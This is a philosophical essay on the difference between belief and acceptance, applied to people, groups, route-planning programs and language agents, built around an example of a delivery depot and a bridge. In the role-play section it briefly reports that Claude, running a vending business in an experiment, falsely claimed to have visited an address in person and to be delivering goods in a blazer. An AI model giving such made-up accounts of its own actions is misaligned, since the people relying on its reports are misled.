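A functionalist can instead point to how the dispatcher and the jurors treat evidence they already have. The dispatcher sees cars on the bridge, but this doesn't affect her route plan. The jurors have heard the tapped phone call and must decide as if they had not. The driver, whose belief is wishful, may give some evidence too little weight but hasn't adopted a policy of ignoring any of it.

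### Why the dispatcher fails the full test

The functionalist replies that acceptance of this kind is only part of the functional role of belief. A believer uses the proposition as a premise by default, wherever it is relevant, and in a way that responds to her evidence. If the dispatcher's husband rings to ask for the quickest way across the river, she tells him to take the north bridge. When a driver mentions that he saw a bus on it, she isn't surprised. When the letter from the highways office comes, she changes her route plan but learns nothing new about the bridge.

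The same test applies to a driver who doubts that the bridge is open but heads north because her dispatcher has told everyone to assume it is. If her sister asked whether to take the bridge to the hospital, she would say she wasn't at all sure it was open.

Soter's psychological account of acceptance supports this reply. She describes acceptance as a kind of gating, in which a person watches for places where her belief would normally affect her reasoning, stops it from doing so, and uses something else in its place. Sometimes this is fairly easy. Someone who decides to accept that an unpunctual friend will be on time for lunch can arrive early, make no other plans, and avoid thinking about the previous occasions. It is much harder for a father who believes that his child has lied about something important and decides to accept her word in general, because his belief may be relevant to almost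 anything they do together.

Gating takes effort, so Soter expects that people will sometimes fall back on what they believe when they are distracted. On a busy morning our dispatcher might tell a customer 20 minutes when she should say 45. Soter's evidence for the mechanism comes from research on emotions, so it depends on how closely beliefs resemble emotions. Still, an experiment could test the prediction, and a functional account can describe this difference between accepting and believing. Soter allows that in principle someone could accept a proposition so successfully that she reasoned and acted exactly as a believer would, but she would have to do deliberately everything the believer did automatically.

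What a person relies on by default, however, does not always settle what they believe. Ben knows the bridge is closed, but when he drives towards it he relies by default on its being open, and he needs a reminder to rely on what the email said. A dispatcher who has worked under the same rule for twenty years may plan around the north bridge without effort. To decide what either of them believes, we also have to look at what Ben says when asked about the bridge and which way the dispatcher drives home.

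### Whether a feeling is still missing

Unlike Cohen, Alston agrees with the functionalist that using a proposition as a premise is part of believing it. His list of a believer's tendencies is much like Schwitzgebel's, and includes being surprised if the proposition turns out to be false and feeling that it is true when she considers it. He thinks someone who accepts a proposition has all these tendencies except the feeling. She may be more hesitant, though, and she accepts what follows from the proposition where a believer would believe it.

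This doesn't fit the dispatcher, who would not be surprised to learn that the bridge is open. But Alston distinguishes accepting a proposition from merely assuming it as a guide to action, and he could say that she only assumes it. His more troublesome example is a philosopher who has weighed the arguments about free will and accepts the libertarian position that some of our choices are free and not determined by anything beforehand. She states it as her view, defends it against objections and draws consequences from it. But the opposing arguments impress her enough to leave her with doubts. It doesn't seem clear to her that we have free will in the way it seems clear that she is sitting at a computer. Alston says that she accepts the position without flatly believing it.

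Unlike the lawyer, she does not confine her view to one context. She also reached it by considering the evidence. A functionalist who wants to agree with Alston therefore has to find some other difference between her and a believer, which may be her doubts. She probably goes on reading her opponents in case they are right, and she might hesitate to blame someone severely if the blame depended on that person having free will. If so, she has not ruled out the possibility that she is mistaken, and she does not have an outright belief as Staffel describes it. Suppose instead that she had ruled it out, never hesitated, and relied on the proposition everywhere without effort, but felt nothing when she considered it. It would then be much less obvious that she lacked the belief.

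Smithies considers the opposite case, in which someone has the feeling of conviction and nothing else. Karl feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse, though he has little evidence for this and plenty against it. Real patients with the Capgras delusion may act on it in some ways, but Smithies stipulates that Karl's conviction has none of the usual effects of a belief, such as making him anxious or prompting him to call the police.

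Smithies argues that Karl is plainly irrational, both because he is convinced without evidence and because he does nothing about it. Imagining or accepting something without evidence is not irrational in this way. If only beliefs are subject to these standards, Karl's feeling must be a belief, even if it lacks the usual effects of one. Smithies accuses functionalists of chauvinism for denying this. They allow that a Martian made of different material can have beliefs, so they should not exclude a man because his beliefs work differently.

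A functionalist can accept that Karl is irrational and deny that only beliefs are subject to these standards. Perhaps we expect a feeling of conviction to respond to evidence because it is normally part of a larger state that does. Karl would then be irrational because he has part of a belief without evidence for it and without the other parts. Smithies thinks this draws the boundary of belief in the wrong place, since the same standards apply on both sides. But if Karl never draws a conclusion from the proposition, never acts on it and would not be surprised to find it false, we learn nothing about him from calling him a believer except that he has the feeling.

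Schwitzgebel's account allows an intermediate answer. His stereotype of a believer includes conscious experiences among other responses, so a person who lacked only the feeling would still match most of it. On a functional account that leaves experience out, she would fully count as a believer. Whether machines accept propositions without believing them depends partly on which of these accounts is right.

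### Groups that accept what no member believes

One question in Cohen's book is whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members believe or what they accept. Mosterín's jurors are a reason to say that it declares what they accept, since all twelve may believe that the defendant did it and still find him not guilty.

Mosterín finds a similar case in cosmology. The equations of general relativity are unmanageable for most possible universes, but cosmologists can solve them for a universe in which matter is spread perfectly evenly, so they accept that ours is like that. According to Mosterín, every cosmologist accepts this and none believes it, because observations show great walls of galaxies with enormous voids between them. Each cosmologist can accept the even universe in her own work, though, whereas a juror can't acquit a defendant by herself.

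Philosophers disagree about whether a group's attitude to a proposition is belief or only acceptance. Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes a proposition when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, even if none of them believes it personally. K. Brad Wray replies that such a group only accepts the proposition, because it adopts its views to suit its goals.

Suppose that every dispatcher at the depot can see traffic on the north bridge, but the letter from the highways office confirming that it is open has not come. The company's website still quotes 45 minutes for a delivery, its invoices charge for the longer route, and its vans all go south. The company relies on the bridge being closed in all its dealings, without reminders. In these respects it comes closer to believing that the bridge is closed than any of its employees do. But it will not change its plans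 until the letter arrives, whatever the dispatchers see.

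## Programs that plan from stored sentences

When a company plans its deliveries by computer, many of the premises it plans from are stored in the computer's memory. Suppose our depot uses a program to plan its routes. When a van goes the long way round, someone will soon explain that the program thinks the north bridge is closed.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, defended ascribing beliefs to machines. He argued that doing so is legitimate when it gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair it.

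McCarthy applies this to thermostats, partly to provoke. He credits a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK) and with the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He admits that we can understand a thermostat well without these beliefs, so ascribing them is legitimate but hardly useful. It was more useful when the upstairs of his own house got too hot, because he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. The downstairs controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve was stuck.

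Ascribing beliefs is more useful when the machine is more complicated. An engineer with a complete listing of the delivery program could in principle work out everything it will do without mentioning beliefs. But she usually can't observe its current state, and simulating it together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. If a van has turned up at a closed bridge, it is quicker to ask whether the program had a false belief about the bridge, or had a true belief and chose badly. If the belief was false, she needs the listing only to find out where it came from.

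These reasons all concern the limits of what we can observe and calculate. A sceptic may object that they only make it convenient to talk as if machines had beliefs, but McCarthy thinks that ascribing beliefs is perhaps never logically required, even for humans. Someone who could calculate the movement of every particle in the driver's body could predict her turn to the north without mentioning her beliefs. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts human beliefs but rejects machine beliefs only because ascribing them is a convenience, though it doesn't establish which beliefs a machine has.

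McCarthy offers criteria for deciding what a machine believes. Let *B*(*s*, *p*) mean that the machine believes the sentence *p* in state *s*. Two engineers might propose different versions of *B* for the same machine. In a good version, the machine believes the more obvious consequences of its beliefs, and those beliefs are fairly consistent and change at a reasonable pace through observation, communication or inference. They also help explain what the machine does, given its goals, and what it asserts, unless it has a reason to lie. If two versions explain equally much, the one with fewer beliefs is better, which is why we ascribe none to stones. The machine believes a particular sentence if every reasonably good version of *B* includes it.

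McCarthy's criteria are close to interpretationism, but he also wants the beliefs to account for changes inside the machine. He does not require the machine to contain the sentences it believes. In an earlier note, *Are Beliefs an Epi-Phenomenon?* (1972), he explains that these sentences belong to our language, not the believer's. We can say that a dog believes its master is holding the ball behind his back without implying that the dog has a language.

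### Which stored sentences are beliefs

Many programs contain sentences, and their designers often call some of these sentences beliefs. In the 1989 survey *The Many Uses of 'Belief' in AI*, Hadley distinguishes six things that researchers meant by the word. On the simplest view, which he calls syntactic, a program believes exactly the sentences in a special region of its memory, its belief base.

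This looks circular, because we still need to know what makes a region of memory a belief base. Hadley solves this by looking at what the agent does with the sentences. If a sentence is in its belief base, the agent is usually willing to act as though the sentence were true. Some sentences are too abstract to act on directly, but the agent is at least willing to use them as premises in derivations that lead to action. Hadley makes an exception for agents that want to conceal their beliefs.

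Price repaired Braithwaite's definition in much the same way. But the test is easier to apply to a program than to a person, because a program's "willingness" to use a sentence need only mean that its planner will retrieve the sentence when it is relevant. An engineer can check this without first deciding what the program believes.

Hadley adds the precondition that the agent can interpret the sentence. He argues that an agent can act on the truth of a sentence only if it knows how to draw consequences from it that mean something in terms of experience. Most AI work on belief, he says, avoided the issue because the systems' human users could interpret the sentences themselves. He sets the problem aside and assumes that the agents he discusses can interpret what they store. The delivery program may not meet this precondition, since it is disputed whether its sentences mean anything to it.

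### The delivery program at work

Suppose that at eight o'clock the program's belief base contains five sentences.

1. The north bridge is open.
2. If the north bridge is open, a van can reach the bakery by the north road in 20 minutes.
3. A van can reach the bakery by the south road in 45 minutes.
4. The baker needs his flour by 9.00.
5. The flour van can't leave before 8.30.

The program also keeps a log of every message it receives, but never reads it. At seven o'clock someone at the highways office sent the message "the north bridge is open", so the log contains that sentence too.

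To plan the flour delivery, the program first retrieves sentences 2 and 3, because both are about reaching the bakery. It can use sentence 3 directly, but sentence 2 has a condition, so the program searches its belief base for "the north bridge is open" and finds it. From sentences 1 and 2 it derives that the trip by the north road takes 20 minutes. A van that leaves at 8.30 will arrive at 8.50 by the north road and at 9.15 by the south road. Only 8.50 is early enough for the baker, so the program plans to send the van north and stores the expected time of arrival.

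At 8.10 a driver reports that the north bridge has closed. The program finds that this contradicts sentence 1 and replaces that sentence with "the north bridge is closed". It also has to withdraw the 20-minute trip and the 8.50 arrival, because it derived both from sentence 1. When it plans again, it can no longer use sentence 2, so it sends the van south and tells the baker to expect his flour at 9.15.

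By Hadley's test, sentence 1 was a belief until 8.10, but the identical sentence in the log was never a belief. The engineer could confirm this at eight o'clock by altering one copy at a time. If she deleted sentence 1, the van would go south, but if she deleted the log entry, or changed its "open" to "closed", the van would still go north. She could rename the belief base "fiction" and the log "beliefs" without changing the van's route, as long as the planner kept reading from the same place. But if she rewrote the planner to search the log whenever the belief base had no answer, the log's sentences would become premises, and the program would acquire the beliefs that came with them.

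An older program might store a single digit for the bridge, 1 for open and 0 for closed, and add an hour to the north road's time whenever the digit is 0. McCarthy would probably say that this program, too, believes the bridge is open, since that explains its choice of road. But it can use the digit in only one calculation. In the newer program, someone can add the sentence "If the north bridge is open, the repair crew has finished", and the program can conclude that the crew has finished without any change to its planner. The stored sentence therefore comes closer to passing Stich's test of inferential integration than the digit, which is more like one of his stored rules of grammar.

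Hadley's test works less well for acceptance. Suppose the company gives the program the dispatcher's old rule to treat the bridge as closed until a letter arrives, and a programmer implements this with two stores. The first contains whatever the drivers' reports support, and the second what the rules require the program to assume. The program plans its routes from the second store, but when an employee asks for the quickest way home, it answers from the first. Hadley would have to call the second store the belief base, because it supplies the premises for the company's plans. A functional account with the conditions we needed for the human dispatcher does better. It counts the contents of the first store as beliefs, because that store responds to all the evidence and supplies the answers whenever no rule applies, and it counts the contents of the second as premises that the program merely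 accepts.

Fewer distinctions can be drawn in a program with only one store. If the program stores "the north bridge is closed" because of the rule, and disregards every driver's report that it is open, it has no other answer to give the employee. Its position is then much like that of the company that waits for its letter.

### What the program could work out

At 7.30 the program has not started to plan the flour delivery. Its five stored sentences already imply that a van can reach the baker by 8.50, but that conclusion is not itself stored in memory, so on the syntactic view the program does not believe it yet.

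Hadley reports a different complaint against the syntactic view. On that view, a program whose memory contains "Mary has a brother" doesn't necessarily believe that Mary has a male sibling, although many people would call this the same belief in other words. Philosophers who want to avoid this result say that we believe propositions, not sentences. A program might then convert each sentence to a standard logical form and count two sentences as one belief if their forms match. But there is no agreement about which sentences should match. G. E. Moore would have denied that everyone who believes Mary has a brother also believes she has a male sibling.

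Database researchers often also counted any sentence logically equivalent to a stored one as a belief, because they cared about the information in a system and not its wording. But as Hadley points out, logic teachers know that people don't always believe every equivalent of what they believe. A student may believe "*p* or *q*" but not yet believe the equivalent sentence "it is not the case that both *p* and *q* are false".

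Other researchers counted as a belief anything an agent could derive from its stored sentences, using a logic that a computer can run in a feasible time. Hadley objects that this would still give the program infinitely many beliefs. From "the north bridge is open" it could derive "the north bridge is open or the baker is a Dane", "the north bridge is open or the baker is a Swede", and so on. An agent may also derive a conclusion and then reject it. Suppose the program works out that a van must have reached the bakery by now, but the van's tracker shows it standing at the north bridge. The program should then drop the conclusion and one of the premises. Hadley concludes that these logics describe what an agent could justifiably come to believe, not what it believes now.

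To get a smaller set, one could say that an agent believes whatever it has stored or could prove within some time *T*. Suppose we ask a friend whether some carpenters are poets, and she pauses for a second and says yes. It seems natural to say that she already believed it, though she had probably never considered the question. We are more reluctant to say so if she needs a long time to answer. Hadley notes that the definition includes sentences the agent may never get round to proving because it is busy with something else. He adds in a footnote that theorem-proving programs could already prove many difficult theorems in a short time. A limit of ten seconds that gave sensible results for the friend would credit such a program with believing theorems that nobody had ever asked it about.

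The remaining use of "belief", for a degree of confidence, does not avoid the problem. A program may estimate a 15 per cent chance that the bridge is closed. It could also estimate how likely that estimate is to be right, and then how likely the second estimate is to be right, but at some point it has to record an estimate and use it. That record is an entry in its belief base of the form "*p* is 15 per cent likely", and we can ask again whether the program believes what follows from it.

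Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, count a consequence of what someone has learned as a belief if the person can see that it is true without conscious effort. Most people who can answer "Is twelve a prime number?" will say that they knew the answer all along, but those who can answer "Is 97 a prime number?" are more likely to say that they worked it out. Someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs clearly also believes that Fido is a dog.

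Kaplan and Schubert give every agent a belief machine, a part that stores what the agent learns and answers questions automatically. TELL(*S*, *p*) is the state that a machine in state *S* enters when it receives the sentence *p*. ASK(*S*, *p*) is the yes-or-no answer that a machine in state *S* must give in finite time when queried about *p*. The agent believes *p* if the answer is yes. TELL need not produce a belief, because the machine can reject a sentence. Other parts of the agent may reason for longer, but the agent doesn't believe what they discover until they TELL it to the machine.

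They describe, for example, a machine that keeps a list of statements in the order it learned them. It answers yes to a query only if the statements on its list imply it fairly directly. If the list contains "the north bridge is open", the machine says yes to "the north bridge is open or the baker is a Dane", because the stored statement is stronger. When it receives something that contradicts its list, it discards the statements responsible and, where it has a choice, discards the ones it learned earliest.

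In the flour delivery example, suppose someone TELLs this machine that the bridge is open, and that if the bridge is open, the trip takes 20 minutes. If we then ASK whether the trip takes 20 minutes, it answers no, because neither statement covers the query by itself. It would not conclude that Fido was a dog either, so it falls well short of the people Kaplan and Schubert describe. They offer it only as an illustration. Now suppose the route planner works out that the trip takes 20 minutes and TELLs the machine, which adds this to its list. At 8.10 the machine is told that the bridge is closed and removes "the north bridge is open". It keeps the statement about the 20-minute trip, since nothing on the list records where that statement came from. A program that uses the machine needs another way to withdraw old conclusions, or it will believe both that the bridge is closed and that a van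 can cross it to the bakery in 20 minutes.

Kaplan and Schubert identify what a machine believes by how it answers, whereas Hadley identifies it by the premises the agent plans from. In a well-designed program, the answers match the premises. They would differ if a programmer added a customer service window that took its answers from the log. At 8.15, callers would hear that the north bridge was open while the planner sent every van south.

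Whichever test we use, the functional account does not require a separate stored sentence for each belief. The driver has never thought about whether her van is heavier than a loaf of bread, but she is ready to rely on it. Similarly, the program at 7.30 is ready to rely on the 8.50 arrival if its planner derives it, whenever it is relevant, in the same routine step that retrieves the stored sentences. Other consequences take far more computation to derive. The travel times in the program's memory may imply that one van could visit 30 villages in six hours, but there are about 2.65 × 10³² orders in which to visit them. A program that tried a billion orders a second would need about eight million billion years, so it is not ready to use the answer even if the answer follows from what it has stored. Between these cases, readiness is a matter of degree, and we have no sharp line for people either.

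### Agents with a memory in English

The delivery program can use only sentences in a form its rules can handle, and can draw only the conclusions those rules allow. A language agent uses a language model instead of such rules. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use as their main example the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023, which live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a short text about its occupation, relationships and goals. The program then repeats four kinds of step.

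- It records what the agent observes as English sentences in a file called the memory stream.
- Because the file soon becomes very long, it gives each memory a score for importance and retrieves those that are relevant to the agent's situation.
- It asks the language model to reflect on these memories, which means drawing more general conclusions from them, for example about the agent's relationships, and it stores the conclusions too.
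- It asks the model for a detailed plan for the day, based on the agent's goals and memories. The plan also goes into the memory stream, and the agent can revise it if something unexpected happens.

Smallville used gpt-3.5-turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT. Such a language model can reason and write fluently, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that it can't form memories or carry out long-term plans by itself, so it depends on the rest of the program for both.

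An agent like this could run our depot. Nobody would have to tell it that a van can't cross a closed bridge, or that a repair crew has probably finished when the bridge reopens, because the language model would supply these premises (whether models really reason from facts held in their weights is a further question). It could also use the news about the bridge for almost anything that can be put into words, such as guessing that the driver's cousin on the repair crew is free for lunch. In this respect it does far better on Stich's test than the rule-based program.

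But the agent's whole memory stream is not a belief base in Hadley's sense, because it can keep sentences that the agent no longer plans from. Suppose the agent writes "The north bridge is open" at 7.00 and adds "A driver says that the north bridge has closed" at 8.10, without deleting the first sentence. If it retrieves only the first, it sends the van north. If it retrieves both, the model has to identify the more recent one and send the van south. If the agent reliably plans from the second sentence after 8.10, then the first, like the entry in the log, is not a belief.

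Agents in 2025 and 2026 use much more capable models, and many of them keep notes in text files between sessions. The distinction between the belief base and the log applies to these files too. Notes that an agent loads whenever it starts work, and plans from, are candidates for belief, while a transcript that it saves and never opens again is only a log. Many cases will fall between these two. An agent might search its old notes only when it recognises that it needs them, and so might plan from an assumption that one of its own notes contradicts, as Ben did when he drove towards a bridge he had read was closed.

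### Which theories of belief include language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether language agents have wellbeing. They begin with belief and desire because, according to most theories, an individual's wellbeing depends on its mental life. They argue that agents like those in Smallville have beliefs according to almost every leading theory of belief.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start with dispositional theories that don't mention conscious experience. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe a proposition is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that proposition and your other beliefs were true. They suggest that a Smallville agent believes a proposition when its memory stream contains a sentence with that content, and desires something when the stream contains a sentence saying that it does. One agent's initial description included the goal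 of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and included their suggestions in its plans. It did this because of what was in its memory, and in general it was disposed to do what would bring about a successful party if its observations were accurate.

The two sentences about the bridge show that having a sentence in the memory stream is not quite enough for belief. We can instead say that the agent believes a proposition if it has a suitable sentence in memory and will retrieve it and rely on it when it matters. A dispositional theory should also require this, since a sentence that never affects the agent gives it no dispositions.

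The party supports an interpretationist argument too. Without the goal of holding a party, little would connect the agent's many conversations or explain why the party gradually came together. Interpretationists can ignore the memory stream and look only at the agent's behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that much simpler systems also have beliefs on many theories of these first two kinds. A program that learns by trial and error could have beliefs on Stalnaker's theory if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. Dennett would exclude a thermometer, because treating it as a physical object explains its behaviour better than attributing beliefs to it does, though McCarthy ascribed beliefs to his thermostat.

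Representational theories are more demanding. Fodor held that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires only if it posits states that meet three conditions. The states must be the kind of thing that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They must have causal powers. And the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want, must be largely true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to deny that the sentences in a language agent's memory meet all three. English sentences can be true or false, the stored sentences help cause what the agent does, and we can predict its behaviour by reasoning from them in the usual way. They add that the agents even have English as a language of thought.

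The delivery program's log shows why the second condition matters. Its entry about the bridge could be true or false, like the one in the belief base, but it didn't affect the vans. The first condition is more controversial, because a sentence in a book can also be true or false, and we say so because of what its readers mean by it. On Fodor's three conditions, it makes no difference whether a sentence is in a file or in the network, provided that it has the right effects. One might object that the memory stream is more like a diary than a mind, because the language model has to read each sentence before the agent can use it. Perhaps the agent's beliefs are states of the model while it is reading, and the file causes them. The agent would then still be a believer, but it would no longer be obvious that its language of thought was English.

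Under functionalism, whether these programs have beliefs depends on which role we take to define belief. David Lewis proposed collecting what everyone takes for granted about beliefs, desires and actions, and then looking for the states that fit. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents have such states almost automatically, because the agents' designers set out to make stored observations and goals work as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology.

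They recognise two kinds of theory on which such agents might not have beliefs. The first includes Schwitzgebel's, on which a being without conscious experiences can be at most a borderline believer. They doubt that experience should be part of the definition of belief. They argue that if advanced aliens visited us, we could know that the aliens had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel's own example of an alien visitor, a tax lawyer called Rudolfo, prompts much the same intuition.

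The other is psychofunctionalism, which takes the role of belief from the best scientific theory of human psychology instead of from common assumptions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that a psychofunctionalist may not grant that language agents have beliefs, because they are so different from us internally. Ned Block objected that such a definition is chauvinistic, since it would also exclude aliens who reasoned and acted as we do but had a different psychology. How much it excludes depends on what the theory of human psychology includes. If the theory includes only that people store information and combine it to make plans, language agents may satisfy it. If it includes that human beliefs fade with disuse, or come to mind more readily in some moods than in others, a file of sentences that never fade will not satisfy it, even if the agent using the file sends every van by the right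 road.

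## Objections from meaning, role play and consciousness

Suppose a language agent at a delivery depot stores the sentence "the north bridge is open", plans every route from it, and would give it up if a driver reported a closure. Many philosophers would still deny that the agent believes the bridge is open. Some think that readiness to reason and act is the wrong test for belief, so no machine could qualify by passing it. Others accept the test, or something close to it, but think that present machines fail, so better engineering might satisfy them.

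### Whether the sentences mean anything

In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the shapes that the rules give, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He doesn't understand a word of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it only follows rules for turning some symbols into others.

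Our route planner seems to fit this description. If an engineer replaced "north bridge" with "glimp" in every stored sentence and every incoming message, the vans would take the same routes. Hadley avoided the problem by assuming that his agents could interpret the sentences they stored.

If Searle is right, the functional account is false, because the man carries out the program perfectly and still understands no Chinese. A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the man, the rulebook and the room together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and still not understand Chinese.

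Suppose the man in Searle's Chinese room has memorized the rules and is out driving when he passes a sign that says in Chinese that the bridge ahead is closed. He can answer written questions about the sign perfectly in Chinese, but he still drives onto the bridge. He relies on the proposition only in written Chinese conversation, so on a functional account he doesn't believe it either. The example shows that being able to converse is not enough for belief, which a functionalist can accept. Searle thought that putting the room inside a robot with cameras and motors would make no difference, since the man inside would only receive and send more symbols. But a robot that ran such a program would stop before the bridge, and it is less obvious that the robot as a whole lacks the belief that the bridge is closed.

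Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different objection in 2020, which is compatible with a functional account. They argued that a system trained only on text cannot connect its words to the world. Seeing traffic on the north bridge typically causes the belief that the bridge is open, but a language model that receives only text never sees traffic. Bender and Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders who send messages along it. An islander then describes a catapult she has invented. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have no idea what she was talking about, because it has never seen a catapult or anything else on the islands.

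In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) have no firm intuition about the octopus. They look instead at the conditions that leading philosophical theories set for mental representation, and argue that language models meet five of them.

- The system has internal states that carry information about the world.
- Those states help to cause what the system does.
- They do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
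- The relations between the states mirror the relations between the things they represent.
- Some process of selection, such as evolution, gave the states this role.

Their main example for the first two conditions is an experiment with Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. The model learned to produce legal moves. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

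A probe might succeed even if the model made no use of the board, because the probe could compute the position from a record of the moves. So the researchers altered the model's internal activity to correspond to a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit it. The engineer at our depot used the same method on the belief base and the log.

The evidence for the other conditions is more varied. Researchers traced the steps inside Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it answered some questions by combining facts it had stored separately. In another experiment, GPT-3 received grids of zeros containing a single 1, with labels for positions to the north or east, and could then label positions to the south and west. As for selection, training keeps the changes that reduce a model's errors, much as evolution keeps the traits that help an organism. Unlike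 mutations, the adjustments made in training are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that this difference matters.

They admit that the evidence is mixed. The rules of Othello resemble a grammar that allows some sequences of moves and forbids others, so learning them may not show much about how a model represents the physical world. Later work also suggested that the Othello model uses thousands of narrow rules to get from positions to moves. Some of the conditions come in degrees, and even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet a few of them.

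They reply to Bender and Koller that cats cause text about cats, so a causal chain runs from the animals to the model. They add that a capable system could form hypotheses about whatever produces the text it receives, as scientists do about things too small to see. Many models now take in images as well. The reply about causal chains seems enough for our purposes, since Price also had only other people's words to go on when he believed that Rome was founded in 753 BC. The depot's agent is in much the same position when it reads a driver's report that the bridge has closed.

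Goldstein and Levinstein find quite strong evidence that language models represent the world. They do not conclude that the models have beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive. The evidence for such dispositions is that agents that write software can divide a large task into steps, test their code, and revise their plans when something fails. The evidence against them is that users set the agents' goals, each session starts without any memory of the last, and small changes to a prompt can lead to very different behaviour.

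The first of these doubts is weak, since the driver's dispatcher sets many of her goals too. The second doesn't apply to agents that keep notes between sessions. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat. If rephrasing a question makes an agent treat the bridge as closed, the agent was not steadily ready to rely on its being open. This objection claims that machines fail the functional test, which experiments can settle.

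In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and argue that it therefore has beliefs and desires. They say that their argument does not presuppose functionalism. They also criticise the popular sceptical claim that a language model is "just" autocomplete. Even if a model is autocomplete, it doesn't follow that it is only autocomplete, just as a van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil but also more than that.

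A sceptic might add that text prediction explains everything a language model does. Cappelen and Dever ask whether "everything" includes understanding and answering questions. If it does, the sceptic has explained these abilities and can't also deny that the model has them. If it doesn't, she has assumed what she set out to prove.

This argument works well against anyone who only describes the machinery, but less well against Searle, who argued that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding. He would also reject its starting point, since the people outside his Chinese room could say just as confidently that the person inside understands their questions.

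### Playing a character

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and two colleagues recommended thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. We can then say that the character it plays is helpful, or thinks the north bridge is open, without supposing that the system itself thinks anything. This distinction is useful. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) describes how Anthropic gave a version of Claude a vending machine business to run. Claude claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, and nothing else it could do fitted these statements, so they make more sense as lines that a human shopkeeper might speak than as beliefs.

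Shanahan and his colleagues avoid strong claims about whether anything mental lies behind the role. Shevlin adapts their idea into the stronger view that chatbots have no mental states, and that we attribute such states to them only as we do to characters in novels. He thinks this view is unstable, because a role needs someone to play it. For example, the actress who played the courier in the film had real beliefs and wishes. If nothing behind a chatbot's character has beliefs, it is hard to explain why treating the character as a believer predicts its replies so well.

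One possible explanation is that the model stitches together fragments of what people have written. Shevlin compares this to the Surrealist game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a story or drawing after seeing only a small part of it. The result usually makes sense although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison suits early models, which wandered from one voice to another. It suits current assistants less well, since they keep a consistent character, take in new information and search the web.

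Shevlin's argument shows at most that something behind the role keeps track of the facts, not that it believes what the character says. A novelist can keep track of what a deluded character thinks about a bridge without sharing the delusion. We can separate a chatbot's beliefs from its role much as we separated the driver's beliefs from her game with her daughter, by asking whether it is still ready to reason from or act on the proposition outside the role. Suppose a chatbot plays a smuggler who swears that the north bridge is closed. If a user interrupts the story to ask which way to drive to the hospital, and the chatbot recommends the north bridge, then the claim that the bridge is closed was only part of the role.

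A critic could answer that the advice about the hospital is part of another role, that of a helpful assistant, and that the chatbot is never outside a role. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, develops a similar idea, but he does not deny that chatbots have beliefs. He adopts Dennett's version of interpretationism because it gives them the best chance of qualifying as believers. In his test, ChatGPT told him that the novelist Balzac was married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on the day of the wedding, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a woman who wanted to see where Balzac, her favourite author, was married should go there. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. By the same standard, it has millions of other beliefs.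 In another trial, however, ChatGPT said that the wedding was in Paris.

Frankish attributes beliefs to a language model but only one desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game, just as a chess computer's only desire is to play chess. People inform, advise and warn each other because they are social creatures who need cooperation, whereas a language model has no needs that informing anyone could meet. In the chat game, the player receives some text and has to produce a reply that is cooperative by human standards, which means roughly that it is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A chatbot says that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it believes this and believes that saying so is a good move. In Frankish's view, it never asserts, warns or apologises.

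On this view, chatbots pass a functional test for belief but fail one for assertion. Suppose a chatbot says that the north bridge is open, but all its other behaviour indicates that it believes the bridge is closed. If Frankish is right, its answer is a bad move in a game but not a lie, because lying requires asserting something.

Frankish considers the alternative view that the chatbot's beliefs are about sentences. It would believe that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" helps produce replies that meet the rule about truth, not that Balzac was married there. Frankish suspects the two descriptions predict the same behaviour. He also compares a chatbot's beliefs to what Dennett calls opinions, which are commitments to the truth of sentences that we may barely understand. If someone asked Frankish for a fact about quarks, he would say that they have half-integer spin, but he could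 explain only vaguely what this means.

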